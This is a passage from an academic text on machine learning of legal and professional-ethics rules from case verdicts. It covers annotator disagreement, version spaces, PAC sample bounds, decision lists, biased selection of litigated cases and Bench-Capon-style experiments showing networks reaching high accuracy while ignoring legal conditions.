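Before encoding a statute, a designer would want to know how many of its terms are likely to cause such trouble. Guitton and colleagues tried to measure this in a 2024 study of four European texts on data protection and human rights. They use "open texture" more broadly than Waismann did, to include vagueness, ambiguity and permanently contested concepts. Under their definition, even "month" has open texture, because a month can last from 28 to 31 days.

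Twenty law students worked in ten pairs, and both members of each pair read the same passages of about 5,000 words. For each word, they asked whether it had more than one quantity, covered a broad range of meanings, lacked an agreed definition or expressed a value. If so, they listed it and rated its open texture from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They considered only the word itself and did not check whether its definition contained further open-textured words, so the study does not cover the regress.

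After the first round, the average kappa was 0.24. The students then saw the words that only their partner had listed and chose which to add, and the average rose to 0.70. Some of the early disagreement was probably oversight, as it is easy to miss a word in a long statute. But in the second round students could add their partner's words and not remove their own, so the lists could only become more alike. The higher figure shows that students will often accept a partner's suggestions, which is weaker evidence of agreement than finding the same words independently.

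Agreement on the ratings was also modest. When both students listed a word, their ratings differed by an average of 1.1 points in the first round and 1.3 in the second. Two people choosing uniformly at random from the five values would differ by only 1.6 points on average, though Guitton and colleagues consider the students' differences small.

The students' final list flagged about 66 per cent of the clauses in the four texts. A list compiled by two other students and two of the researchers flagged about 60 per cent, mostly the same clauses. This suggests that a small team can find the clauses that need attention, although the researchers had deliberately chosen texts with many vague terms. Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues have since proposed using language models to find these clauses.

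Even a perfect list of vague terms would not show how much people disagree about cases. Two lawyers can both flag "undue delay" as vague and still agree that ten years is too long. On Waismann's narrower definition, the list would be pointless because it would include almost every empirical word.

### Error and disagreement

When several people label the same cases, a learner has to handle labels that conflict. ILASP lets the user decide how far to trust each label by giving the example a penalty. It then looks for the hypothesis that minimises the length of its rules plus the penalties of the examples it fails to explain. Suppose one architect was acquitted for no obvious reason, and an exception that explains the acquittal would add 4 to the length of the rules. ILASP learns the exception if the penalty is 10, but not if it is 3.

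Graded labels keep more information than yes-or-no labels. Balagopalan and colleagues averaged the 20 judgements of each item, so a label of 0.7 means 70 per cent of people saw a violation. But an average does not show why people differ. On the five-point scale that Licato and colleagues used, a mean of 3 can come from raters who all found a case borderline, or from two equal groups who confidently chose 1 and 5.

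Treating such averages as probabilities creates a further problem when a rule has several conditions. Suppose that 80 per cent of raters accept each of three conditions. If their judgments of each condition are independent, about 51 per cent accept all three. If the same raters reject every condition, 80 per cent accept all three, and if different raters reject each condition, only 40 per cent do. The averages are the same in all three situations, so the program needs the individual raters' labels to determine whether a majority would accept the verdict.

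These methods all work best when the conflicting labels are errors. A tired rater who overlooks a certificate has got a fact wrong, and she would probably correct the label if somebody pointed it out. With enough careful raters, the majority will usually be right. But if raters know all the facts and still disagree about whether the smoke alarm salesman exploited fear, adding more raters will only give a better estimate of how many people hold each view. On Hart's account, there may be no correct answer until someone with authority decides.

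Slips are hard to tell from genuine disagreements in practice. The EU legislation study tried to separate them in stages. The students first learned where they disagreed, without seeing one another's labels, and could change their own. Agreement on prohibitions rose from 0.49 to 0.71, which suggests that many of the conflicts were slips. Agreement on powers rose only from 0.25 to 0.35. One of the researchers then corrected the remaining labels that he thought broke the guidelines, hoping to leave only genuine disagreements. Agreement on prohibitions reached 0.98, but *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* concedes that he had probably imposed his own interpretation.

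Many datasets give no way to check for this. In *I beg to differ*, Braun reviewed 29 publications to see how researchers handle disagreement when they label legal texts, and found that most described their labelling process in one sentence at most. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work on explaining predicted case outcomes relied on a single expert, whose labels cannot show whether lawyers disagree.

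A committee that wants a program to learn its professional code could ask several members to label each predicate separately and give their reasons. If a member changes her label after seeing a fact she had missed, the program can safely use the new one. If members still disagree when they all have the same facts, the committee can vote on what the term means, or the program can record the case as unsettled.

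## What a finite set of cases leaves undecided

Even if a committee's members agree on what its terms mean, and describe and judge every past case alike, many different rules will still fit those cases but give different verdicts on the next one. Lawyers knew this problem long before computer scientists did, because a court that follows precedent must first derive a rule from earlier decisions.

### One snail, many rules

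The ratio decidendi of a case is the rule on which its outcome rests and the part of the decision that binds later courts. In a 1930 article, the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart proposed finding it by identifying the facts that the judge treated as material to the outcome and setting the others aside. Under this method, the ratio is that those facts lead to that outcome, even if the judge announced a broader or narrower rule.

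Julius Stone, another legal scholar, objected in 1959 that this method yields many rules from a single decision, because each material fact can be described more or less generally. His example was *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which the House of Lords held that a maker of ginger beer could be liable to a woman who said that a decomposed snail in her bottle had made her ill, even though a friend had bought the drink. In a simplified version of Stone's analysis, the snail could stand for snails, any foreign body or anything harmful; the ginger beer for bottled drinks, food and drink or any product; and the defendant for makers of drinks, all manufacturers or anyone who works on an article. Three facts with three levels each give 27 rules, and Stevenson, the maker, is liable under all of them.

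In 1935, the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for much of the British Empire, heard a case in which the rules give different results. A man had developed dermatitis from chemicals left in his woollen underpants. The court applied the snail case and found for him. A court that had read the snail case as a rule about food and drink could have found against him.

The judge's own words may not help either. Lord Atkin's speech in *Donoghue* contains both a very general principle, that people must take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbour", and a much narrower statement about manufacturers whose goods cannot be inspected before they reach the consumer.

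A labelled case usually comes without a written opinion. For a decision without one, Goodhart would have treated every recorded fact as material unless it was plainly irrelevant, which produces a very narrow rule. XHAIL, the ILP system behind the customer-service example, starts from much the same rule but then deletes as many conditions as the cases allow. The same verdict therefore supports both a cautious lawyer's rule, at the narrow end of Stone's ladder, and XHAIL's, at the broad end.

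*What About the Precedent* (Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) compared Goodhart's view with Lord Halsbury's view that a precedent's arguments matter most. The study used judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and the earlier cases that its judges cited. The arguments in those earlier cases carried more information about the new outcome than the facts did, although the facts mattered more for some legal provisions. This result concerns statistical prediction in one court and does not show what makes a precedent binding. But if disciplinary decisions are similar, a learner given only facts and verdicts lacks the more useful part of the record.

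### The version space

In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the set of surviving rules a name. The version space is the set of all hypotheses in the hypothesis space H that fit every labelled case so far:

VS = {h ∈ H : h(x) = y for every case x with verdict y}

Three factors from the architects' disclosure rule are enough for an example: the statement is public (a), the architect receives payment for it (b), and she does not mention any payment (c). If each hypothesis is a conjunction, a list of factors that must all be present for a violation, there are eight hypotheses: the empty list, which makes every statement a violation, and a, b, c, ab, ac, bc and abc.

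The committee has decided two cases. It found that a public, paid statement that did not mention the payment, {a, b, c}, was a violation, and that an unpaid private remark, {c}, was acceptable. All eight hypotheses fit the first case. The second rules out the empty list and the list containing only c, so six remain.

| Factors present | Survivors that make it a violation | Survivors that accept it | Result |
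|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | all six | acceptable |
| c | none | all six | acceptable (already decided) |
| a | a | the other five | undecided |
| b | b | the other five | undecided |
| a, b | a, b, ab | ac, bc, abc | undecided |
| a, c | a, ac | the other four | undecided |
| b, c | b, bc | the other four | undecided |
| a, b, c | all six | none | violation (already decided) |

Two verdicts thus settle three of the eight possible cases and leave five undecided. One undecided case is {a, b}, in which an architect is paid for a public statement and discloses it. Under three of the six surviving rules this is a violation, and under the other three it is not. The even split reflects only which rules the hypothesis space contains, so it does not show that a violation is as likely as not.

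Mitchell's method represents the whole version space by storing only its most specific member (abc) and its most general members (a and b), since every conjunction in between also fits. A program can also use the version space to choose which case to ask about next. A verdict on {a, b} rules out three of the remaining conjunctions either way, but it leaves only two cases undecided if the committee accepts the statement, compared with four if it finds a violation.

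The two verdicts settled only one new case, the one with no factors, and only because the hypotheses were restricted to conjunctions. If any pattern of verdicts may be the rule, there are 2⁸ = 256 hypotheses, of which 64 fit the two decided cases. For each of the other six cases, 32 of the 64 give "violation" and 32 give "acceptable", so the learner has no basis for choosing between them. Mitchell called a restriction such as "conjunctions only" a bias, and argued that no program can generalise without one. In ILP, the designer supplies much of this bias through the mode declarations.

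### Is the undecided region Hart's penumbra?

The five undecided cases resemble Hart's penumbra of debatable cases around a settled core, but undecided and debatable cases overlap only by luck. A designer could still have the program refer a case to a person whenever the surviving rules disagree. That would improve on the learners described so far, most of which pick one rule and apply it to everything.

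No architect would find {a, b} debatable, because the code requires disclosure and she disclosed. The case is undecided only because the program was given two verdicts and not the code itself. More past verdicts would settle it, but they would not settle the doubt about Hart's electric toy car.

The opposite mismatch, in which the surviving rules agree about a case with new features, is more dangerous. The shouted warning about the falling balcony is public, paid and made without disclosing the fee, {a, b, c}, so it is a violation under all six rules. A firm's chat program that answers strangers in the style of its founder may have the same three factors, and would then be a violation too. The rules agree about both cases because none of them can take the new features into account.

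If the committee then acquits the architect with the balcony, two cases with the same description have opposite verdicts, and the version space is empty. An empty version space is a useful warning, although a typing mistake could also cause it.

Mitchell and Hart also differ over what a new verdict does. In Mitchell's model, a verdict on {a, b} reveals which rules were wrong all along, whereas Hart's park authority makes a new choice when it rules on the toy car.

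### How many cases are enough?

It may be enough for a learner to eliminate the rules that would often give wrong verdicts, rather than every wrong rule. In 1984, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced a framework for this weaker aim, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) surveys the field that grew out of it, including proofs that some kinds of rule are computationally hard to learn.

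The basic bound on the number of cases takes only a few steps, which Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, repeats from earlier work by Blumer and colleagues. Call a rule bad if it misjudges more than a share ε of cases. The chance that a given bad rule fits one randomly drawn case is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it fits m independent cases is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ. If the hypothesis space contains |H| rules, the chance that at least one bad rule fits all m cases is at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ. This chance is no greater than δ if

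m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

where ln is the natural logarithm. With that many cases, the learner can choose any rule in H that fits them all. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule will misjudge no more than a share ε of future cases.

With ten yes-or-no factors, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conjunctions, because for each factor a conjunction can require it to be present, require it to be absent or ignore it. If ε and δ are both 0.05, the bound is about 280 cases. If any pattern of verdicts is allowed, the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible descriptions give 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, and the bound is about 14,260 cases.

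The second figure exceeds the number of possible descriptions because random cases keep repeating the common ones. The bound gives a number of cases that is always sufficient, but fewer are often enough. If all 1,024 descriptions were equally frequent, for example, about 3,070 random cases would leave only 5 per cent of them unseen on average.

The 5 per cent of errors that its guarantee allows can all fall on the same kind of case. If one paid public statement in a thousand is an emergency warning, a rule that wrongly condemns every such warning but is right about all the others is 99.9 per cent accurate on these statements. Lowering ε to 0.001 raises the requirement for conjunctions to about 13,980 cases, and the rule could still be wrong about any exception rarer than one in a thousand. The learner also may not have found the committee's actual rule, since a different rule that gives the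 right verdict in enough cases would satisfy the guarantee.

### Decision lists

Conjunctions can be learned from relatively few cases, but they cannot express a rule with several independent grounds for the same verdict. Allowing arbitrary rules removes that limit but requires too many cases. Rivest proposed a compromise called the decision list, a series of "if … then … else if …" steps. The first step whose condition holds determines the verdict, and a final step covers all remaining cases. Rivest describes such a list as a general pattern with exceptions, which appear near the top.

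The sale-of-goods rules from the study by Athakravi and colleagues, with their exception to an exception, fit into a list that checks one factor at a time:

1. If the goods were not damaged, the seller has not deprived the buyer.
2. Otherwise, if they did not arrive on time, the seller has not deprived the buyer.
3. Otherwise, if the damage was not repairable, the seller has deprived the buyer.
4. Otherwise, if the buyer set no repair period, the seller has deprived the buyer.
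5. Otherwise, if the seller did not repair the goods in time, the seller has deprived the buyer.
6. Otherwise, the seller has not deprived the buyer.

Rivest's learning procedure looks for a condition such that all the cases that meet it have the same verdict. It adds that condition and verdict to the list as the next step, removes those cases and repeats the process with the rest. Picking a poor condition early can make the list longer, but the procedure will still find a list that fits the cases if one of the permitted kind exists.

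The program may find a different list from the one above. The sale-of-goods record consists of the default case and three judgments. In one possible run, the program first finds that the seller won whenever the goods were undamaged. Of the two remaining cases, it finds that the seller lost the one in which the damage was not repairable. A final step covers the last case. Under this shorter list, the seller wins the disputed fourth case, in which the damage was repairable but no repair came in time. If the program had tried "not repaired in time" before "not repairable", the buyer would have won. The outcome of a lawsuit can therefore depend on a programming detail, the order in which conditions are tried.

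How many cases a decision list needs depends on k, the number of factors that a step may check together. For n factors, Rivest bounds the number of lists by taking every permitted condition, letting it be absent or paired with either verdict, and allowing any order. With c conditions, this gives 3ᶜ × c! lists. The resulting requirements, with ε and δ again at 0.05, are approximately:

| Permitted rules | Ten factors | Twenty factors |
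|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 280 | 500 |
| Decision lists, one factor per step | 1,430 | 3,240 |
| Decision lists, up to two factors per step | 14,260 | 108,830 |
| Any pattern of verdicts | 14,260 | 14.5 million |

With two factors per step and ten factors in total, Rivest's count would give a requirement of 21,850, which is higher than the requirement for arbitrary rules, because it counts many lists that lead to the same verdicts. The table uses the lower figure. Lists with longer steps gain an advantage only as factors are added, because their requirement grows polynomially while the requirement for arbitrary rules grows exponentially.

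Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, found a false step in a proof by Rivest about how much more decision lists can express than simpler formulas. They proved a stronger theorem from which his result follows.

Other limits matter more for a code of ethics. Rivest assumed that the given factors are sufficient to define the concept exactly. He also left open whether a program can learn lists efficiently when some verdicts are wrong or when some factors are missing from a case. A committee's records would usually contain such errors or gaps. The ILP experiments on ethics and criminal law described so far also all used fewer than 280 cases.

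### Disputed cases are not a random sample

The bound also assumes that the learner's cases and the future cases are independent draws from the same distribution, which can be any distribution. Cases that reach a court or a disciplinary panel fail this condition if the learned rule is used for everyday conduct.

George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in a 1984 article, whose model Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set out and assess. Imagine all disputes on a line, ordered by how far the defendant departed from the legal standard. Both sides know the standard, but each estimates with some error where their own case lies. They go to trial if

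P_p − P_d > (C − S)/J

where P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win, C and S are the total costs of a trial and of a settlement, and J is the sum at stake.

Suppose the plaintiff places the case at the standard and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower. Their estimates of the plaintiff's chances are 50 and 16 per cent, a gap of 34 points. If both instead see the case as two standard deviations weaker, their estimates fall to about 2 and 0.1 per cent, a gap of about 2 points. If a trial costs a tenth of the sum at stake more than settling, the first pair goes to court and the second settles, so close cases are more likely to reach trial.

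The evidence supports the general claim that tried cases are unrepresentative, but the direction of the bias varies. In a study of medical malpractice claims that Klerman and Lee consider perhaps the best test, experts reviewed the files of both settled and tried claims. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10 per cent of the time and the others 23 per cent, so training data drawn from the trials would include too many blameless doctors. In thirteenth-century English private prosecutions, by contrast, juries found defendants guilty in 82 per cent of the litigated cases and 37 per cent of those that the parties had tried to settle. A third study, of contingent-fee cases in New York, found little or no selection.

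Priest and Klein's better-known prediction, that plaintiffs will win about half of all trials under certain conditions, has only modest support. It is most plausible when nearly every case settles. But Klerman and Lee estimate that about two-thirds of cases settle in the United States, and often 20 per cent or fewer elsewhere. Therefore, a designer cannot use a standard formula to correct a set of judgments.

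Selection does not always harm a learner. If the rule is a single threshold on a line, the most informative cases are those close to it on either side. Selection becomes a problem when disputes concern only some of a rule's conditions. Suppose architects contest a charge only when they can argue that their statement was private. Every disputed case then involves an undisclosed payment, and the panel's verdict depends on whether the statement was public. The rule "a public statement is a violation" fits all these verdicts and will correctly predict every future one. But applied to everyday practice, it would classify almost any architect who gives a lecture as a violator.

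One remedy is to record more than court judgments. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) covers 102,721 American civil cases and estimates at each filing whether the plaintiff will win, lose or settle. This keeps the settled cases in the data, but a settlement does not show who was in the right. The malpractice study's method is closer to what a code of ethics needs, since experts judged claims that no court had decided. A professional body could likewise have experts judge ordinary, undisputed conduct.

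### Cases that somebody has chosen

Someone may also choose the cases strategically. In *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation*, Dutz, Shao and colleagues (2025) model a high court that decides cases by a fixed rule and a lower court that learns from those decisions. A litigator who knows both courts' methods picks the cases the high court will hear, hoping to influence the rule the lower court learns.

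In the simplest version of the model, each case is a point on a line, and the lower court follows the nearest precedent. Suppose there are no precedents and the lower court finds for every plaintiff. The litigator wants plaintiffs to lose in 90 per cent of cases and win in the rest, while the high court wants the opposite outcome in every case. The litigator can get most of what they want by bringing one case from the 10 per cent in which they favour the plaintiff. The high court rules against the plaintiff, and this ruling is the only precedent, so the lower court then rules against every plaintiff. Although the litigator loses that case, the lower court now decides 90 per cent of cases the way they want, up from 10 per cent.

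Dutz and colleagues describe their model as highly stylised and do not claim that real courts behave this way. But their example shows that a learner can be given only labels that are correct by the high court's own rule and still learn a rule that disagrees with the high court nine times out of ten. Checking the labels for mistakes would not have revealed the problem. A disciplinary body that prosecutes only its strongest cases, or a trainer who invents only vivid examples, could unintentionally have a similar effect.

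A well-meaning teacher can also make learning much faster by choosing the cases. For a conjunction of ten factors, a teacher who knows the rule needs at most 11 cases instead of 280. One or two violations show which factors do not matter, and each remaining case lacks exactly one of the conditions required for a violation, so it is acceptable. The trainers who invented cases for the customer-service chatbot taught in roughly this way, which helps explain how a handful of examples could be enough, but a teacher who can do this could also have written the rule down.

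### When the norm changes

A panel that decides 20 cases a year would take 14 years to collect 280. The norm may change in that time, and the old and new verdicts may then contradict each other, so that no rule fits them all. Or the program may find a rule that fits them all by accident. For example, if a panel became stricter around the time architects started to post their opinions online, the program could learn to treat online statements as worse than printed ones.

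Edwina Rissland and Timur Friedman looked for such changes in a 1995 study of American bankruptcy law. Under Chapter 13 of the Bankruptcy Code, a person in debt can keep their property and repay creditors under a plan, which they must propose in "good faith". The code does not define the term, and courts have disagreed about what it requires. Rissland and Friedman gave a program the courts' decisions in chronological order, and it built decision trees from them. A decision tree checks one factor at a time and branches on the answer, with the most informative factor usually at the top. If courts start to care about different factors, the program has to reorganise the tree as new cases come in, so a change in the tree's structure is a sign that the concept may have changed.

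This approach doesn't depend on courts announcing that they have changed their minds, which helps because courts often present a new reading as the old one. However, trees built from few cases are unstable, and one odd judgment can put a different factor at the top even when nobody's idea of good faith has changed. The program can wait for more cases to be sure, but it keeps applying the old rule in the meantime.

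Using only recent cases has a similar drawback. If the panel's norm changes every five years, the program never has more than about 100 current cases, well below the number the bound requires even for conjunctions. ILED, the incremental learner the chatbot uses, is badly suited to changing norms because it never deletes a clause. A better design would record the date of each case and let a person decide which old verdicts still count.

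### When there is no right answer yet

Rivest's framework assumes that a correct rule exists before learning starts and assigns a verdict to every possible case. If Hart is right about the toy car, no verdict exists yet for the learner to match, so an error rate of 5 per cent has no meaning for that part of the park rule.

Unforeseen cases are often too rare to affect the average, which makes the guarantee about ordinary cases more useful than a sceptic might allow. But a new kind of case can become common. Once parents can buy electric toy cars, the park authority may meet one every weekend, and its cases will no longer come from the distribution the learner was trained on.

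Recalling which rule it had in mind would not settle the matter for the committee either, because its memory of its intentions is one more finite set of data. Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein describes somebody who has never added a number as large as 57, and a sceptic who claims that by "plus" this person has always meant a function that equals the sum for smaller numbers and is otherwise 5. Past additions cannot refute the sceptic, and neither can any instruction the person remembers, because its words are open to the same doubt. This doubt applies to arithmetic as much as to ethics, so it gives a designer no reason to distrust professional rules in particular. In practice, a designer can avoid the problem by leaving functions like the sceptic's out of the hypothesis space.

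### Must a learnable moral term have a pattern?

Some philosophers doubt that even the cases everyone considers settled follow a rule. Moral particularists hold that sound moral judgement does not depend on principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* names Aristotle as a possible forerunner of this view, since he thought that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part".

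The name "moral particularism" often covers two claims. The first is that no finite set of exceptionless principles states, in purely descriptive terms, when a moral verdict is justified. The second is that the same consideration can count in favour of one act and against another. For example, pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but pleasure in somebody's pain counts against it. One can accept either claim without the other.

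The second claim poses no great difficulty for a rule learner. A decision list can express a rule in which each of two factors reverses the other's effect, but only if it checks both factors in the same step. With twenty factors, allowing such checks raises the number of cases required from about 3,240 to about 108,830, which is large but still finite.

The first claim would be more serious. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith attacked it in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, a chapter published in 2000, while remaining open to the second. They start with how new facts change a verdict. Breaking a promise seems wrong, then right when we learn that it was necessary to save a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. Descriptive information therefore guides such judgements. People also learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples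 and then apply it to new acts. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be inexplicable if right acts had nothing descriptive in common, so people must have picked up a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

The sample-size bounds give this argument some support. If verdicts followed no pattern, a learner would have to see most of the possible descriptions before it could do well, and nobody has had that much moral instruction. But the bounds require only that the learner's hypothesis space be small and contain a nearly correct rule, which need not be stated in descriptive factors. A rule in terms of cruelty or exploitation may be short and easy to learn even though cruel acts share no feature that one could describe without already judging them.

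Particularists call this possibility shapelessness. Jackson, Pettit and Smith further argue against it that a predicate must apply because of how things are, so there should be something in how things are that all its instances share. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, finds no compelling reason in this argument to reject shapelessness and concludes that a particularism built on it remains tenable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* adds an argument from experience: philosophers have spent lifetimes on concepts such as knowledge and truth without finding conditions that most of them accept. This is some reason to doubt that such conditions exist, but a fairly weak one, because people can also follow patterns they can't put into words, as native speakers do with grammar.

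Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, replied that people can learn from examples without extracting principles from them, and suggested neural networks as a model of how this might work. Marcello Guarini tried this in 2006 by training a small network on short descriptions of one person killing another or letting them die, including the consequences and motives such as self-defence or revenge. The network learned to classify cases without any explicit moral principle in its program, which supports Dancy. But Guarini argued that principles better explain how people reconsider a case and reclassify it, because a person who revises a verdict usually has to identify a difference between two cases and say why it matters.

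The network computes a fixed function from descriptions to verdicts, which is a pattern in Jackson, Pettit and Smith's sense, so its success does not refute them. It does not refute shapelessness either, because Guarini's descriptions already contained morally loaded terms. Calling an act "self-defence", for example, is partly a judgement about who was entitled to do what. The chatbot's short rule about spreading false beliefs has the same limitation, since it shows a pattern only among human judgements of that kind.

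A designer can get some evidence of whether professional verdicts follow a pattern in the recorded factors by watching how the rule set grows. If they do, the number of exceptions should level off as more cases arrive. If they do not, the program will keep needing new exceptions, and the list will become almost as long as the record. Rivest regards such a list as uninteresting and notes that answers that are not short may predict poorly. But steady growth would not prove the particularists right, because it would also occur if the vocabulary lacked one important factor.

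## Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

A rule set that has stopped growing and predicts almost every new verdict may still rest on the wrong conditions. This is hard to check with real verdicts because nobody knows the true rule. Some researchers have therefore written their own rule, generated thousands of cases from it, and checked which of its conditions a program recovers.

### A benefit with six conditions

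One such rule governs the fictional hospital-visiting benefit on which HeRO scored 99.8 per cent. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented it to find out whether neural networks could learn a legal rule from decided cases alone. A neural network passes the recorded features of a case through layers of connected nodes, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs match the verdicts. A claimant is entitled to the benefit if six conditions hold:

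1. The claimant has reached pensionable age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the United Kingdom.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is within a set distance if the patient is an in-patient, and beyond it if the patient is an out-patient.

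Twelve features record these facts, and with the 52 irrelevant ones each case has 64.

He acknowledges that the benefit does not really have open texture. The six conditions settle every possible case, and the problem looks open-textured only to someone who doesn't know them. He got much the same results when he blurred the sharp boundaries. The task is still easier than learning "good faith", because there is a complete rule to find.

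The training set had 2,400 cases. Half the claimants met all six conditions. The other half were six groups of 200, each built to fail a different condition, with random values for everything else. On 2,000 new cases generated in the same way, networks with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers between input and output) gave the right verdict 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 per cent of the time.

Bench-Capon then made up claimants aged 0 to 100 who met every condition except, in some cases, the one about age. The networks with one and two hidden layers awarded the benefit even to small children. The third network responded to age and sex, but it set the pensionable age far too low and put the ages for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three on the ordinary test. Distance did not affect the decisions of any of the networks.

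### How a learner can skip a condition

The networks could ignore two conditions because of how Bench-Capon had generated the refused claims. A claimant built to fail on distance has random values for everything else, so usually fails another condition too. A network that checks only that other condition still gives the right verdict.

Bench-Capon estimated the effect by assuming that random values fail any given condition half the time. Suppose a learner applies k of the six conditions perfectly and treats the rest as always met. Of the 1,200 refused claims, it will then wrongly accept

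200 × (6 − k) / 2ᵏ

The table compares this with data in which every refused claimant fails exactly one condition. On that data, the learner would wrongly accept 200 × (6 − k) claimants.

| Conditions learned | Accuracy if refused claimants can fail several conditions | Accuracy if each fails exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 96.9% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 99.0% | 83.3% |
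| 5 | 99.7% | 91.7% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

Ignoring two conditions lowers accuracy by only one percentage point on the first kind of data but by nearly 17 on the second. Bench-Capon's networks scored between 72 and 77 per cent on cases of the second kind. That is below the 83.3 per cent they would have scored if they had learned the other four conditions perfectly, which suggests that they had learned some of those four badly too.

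He then trained new networks on data in which each refused claimant failed only one condition. The largest never got much above 80 per cent accuracy, but the other two reached about 98 per cent on cases of that kind. The gap between their age thresholds for men and women was now the correct five years, but both thresholds were still 15 years too low, and their verdicts changed with distance at about 40 miles instead of 50.

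The network with one hidden layer ignored age before the change and used it in roughly the right way afterwards. It scored 99.25 per cent on the original test both times, so nobody could have detected the difference from that score.

Real records might resemble the better training set. Bench-Capon suggests that people mostly claim a benefit when they have some chance of getting it, so those who are refused will tend to fail on only one or two conditions. But this assumes that claimants know the conditions, and such refusals help only if they are spread over all of them.

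### Testing one condition at a time

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated Bench-Capon's experiment with modern software and averaged the results over 50 runs. They also measured what Bench-Capon had only plotted, by building two large test sets in which the verdict depends on a single condition. In the first, every claimant meets the other five conditions, so the verdict depends only on age and sex. In the second, it depends only on distance and the type of patient.

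The first two rows below give the range across the three networks, and the last two give the results for the smallest network.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age and sex only | Distance and patient only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99% | 71–73% | 50–53% | 50% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 81–83% | 60–65% | 64–67% |
| 2,400 single-failure cases | 96% | 91% | 86% | 86% |
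| 50,000 single-failure cases | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97% |

A program that paid everybody would score 50 per cent on the distance test, the same as the networks in the first row. On the age test, a program that refused everybody would score 57.5 per cent, more than any of those three networks.

The way the data were generated explains these results. Random values fail most of the conditions more often than Bench-Capon assumed in his estimate. The contributions condition, for example, fails in 26 of the 32 possible combinations of years. A claimant built to fail on age therefore meets the other five conditions only about 0.7 per cent of the time. A training set of 2,400 should contain one or two claimants who fail on age alone and about one who fails on distance alone. Among 50,000 cases, about 29 fail on age alone and about 22 on distance alone.

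An ordinary test can hardly detect the fault because it contains so few such cases. A program that ignored age and distance but applied the other four conditions perfectly would score about 99.8 per cent, the same as the networks trained on 50,000 cases.

The networks could learn the age and distance conditions. When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant features, accuracy was around 99 per cent on every test. In the full version of the task, the networks learned more about age and distance from 2,400 single-failure cases than from 50,000 ordinary ones.

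Steging and colleagues turned this into a general procedure, which they compare to the way programmers test software one component at a time. The first step is to measure the program's ordinary accuracy. If it is high enough, someone who knows the field designs cases that depend on one condition, and the program's verdicts on them are checked. GenEth's test against five ethicists included only the first step.

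### Liability without fault

The benefit is fictional, but Steging and colleagues also tried the procedure on two articles of the Dutch civil code about damages. Under these articles, someone must repair damage if they caused it by an unlawful act that is imputable to them. An act is unlawful if it violates a right, a statutory duty or an unwritten rule of proper conduct, though a justification can excuse violating a right or a statutory duty. An act is imputable if it results from the person's fault or from a cause for which the law or common opinion makes them answerable. There is no duty to repair if the violated statute was not meant to prevent that kind of damage.

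Such a case has ten yes-or-no features, so there are 1,024 possible cases, 112 of which involve a duty to repair. Steging, Renooij and colleagues, including Bench-Capon, published the full list in *Arguments, rules and cases in law* (2023), along with benefit cases of both kinds, for other researchers to use. The published formulas swap the names "unlawful" and "imputable", but the sizes of the test sets fit the statute's use of the words.

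Networks trained on every possible case scored 100 per cent or close to it, as a simple table of the cases would. Steging and colleagues then trained networks on 500 cases, which included about 35 per cent of the possible ones. These networks still scored 98 to 99 per cent on ordinary tests, but they scored 93 to 96 per cent on cases that depended only on whether the act was unlawful and 91 to 94 per cent on cases that depended only on imputability.

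The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because 112 of the 128 cases in that test involve a duty, and a program that always answered "duty" would score 87.5 per cent. Nearly all the errors fell on the other 16 cases, in which nobody was answerable for the act. Steging and colleagues report that the largest network got 87.5 per cent of these wrong, but the accuracy they give for the same network implies about two-thirds. Even on the lower figure, the network would get most such cases wrong and make people pay for harm that was not their fault, despite being right 98 per cent of the time.

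Again, the training data contained very little about the missing condition. Of the 912 possible cases without a duty, only those 16 fail on imputability alone. The smaller training set has 250 cases without a duty, so it would include about four of the 16.

In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied the procedure to a legal experts' model of the right to a fair trial, with 32 factors grouped into five issues. They scored the networks with a correlation coefficient on which 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The ordinary score was 99.5, but the scores on the two most complex issues were only 93.1 and 94.9. After training on cases in which at most one issue failed, those two scores rose to 98.3 and 99.1. The benefit was largest for small training sets, which is encouraging for a professional body with few cases. It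 also persisted when up to roughly 30 per cent of the recorded factors were wrong.

### Do readable rules escape the problem?

Bench-Capon had trouble finding out what his networks had learned, whereas one can read the conditions in explicit rules directly. When he tried to rank the features by their influence, two irrelevant ones ranked above sex, and distance and patient type showed hardly any influence. A claimant can qualify with either value of distance or patient type in the right combination, so neither feature has much influence on its own.

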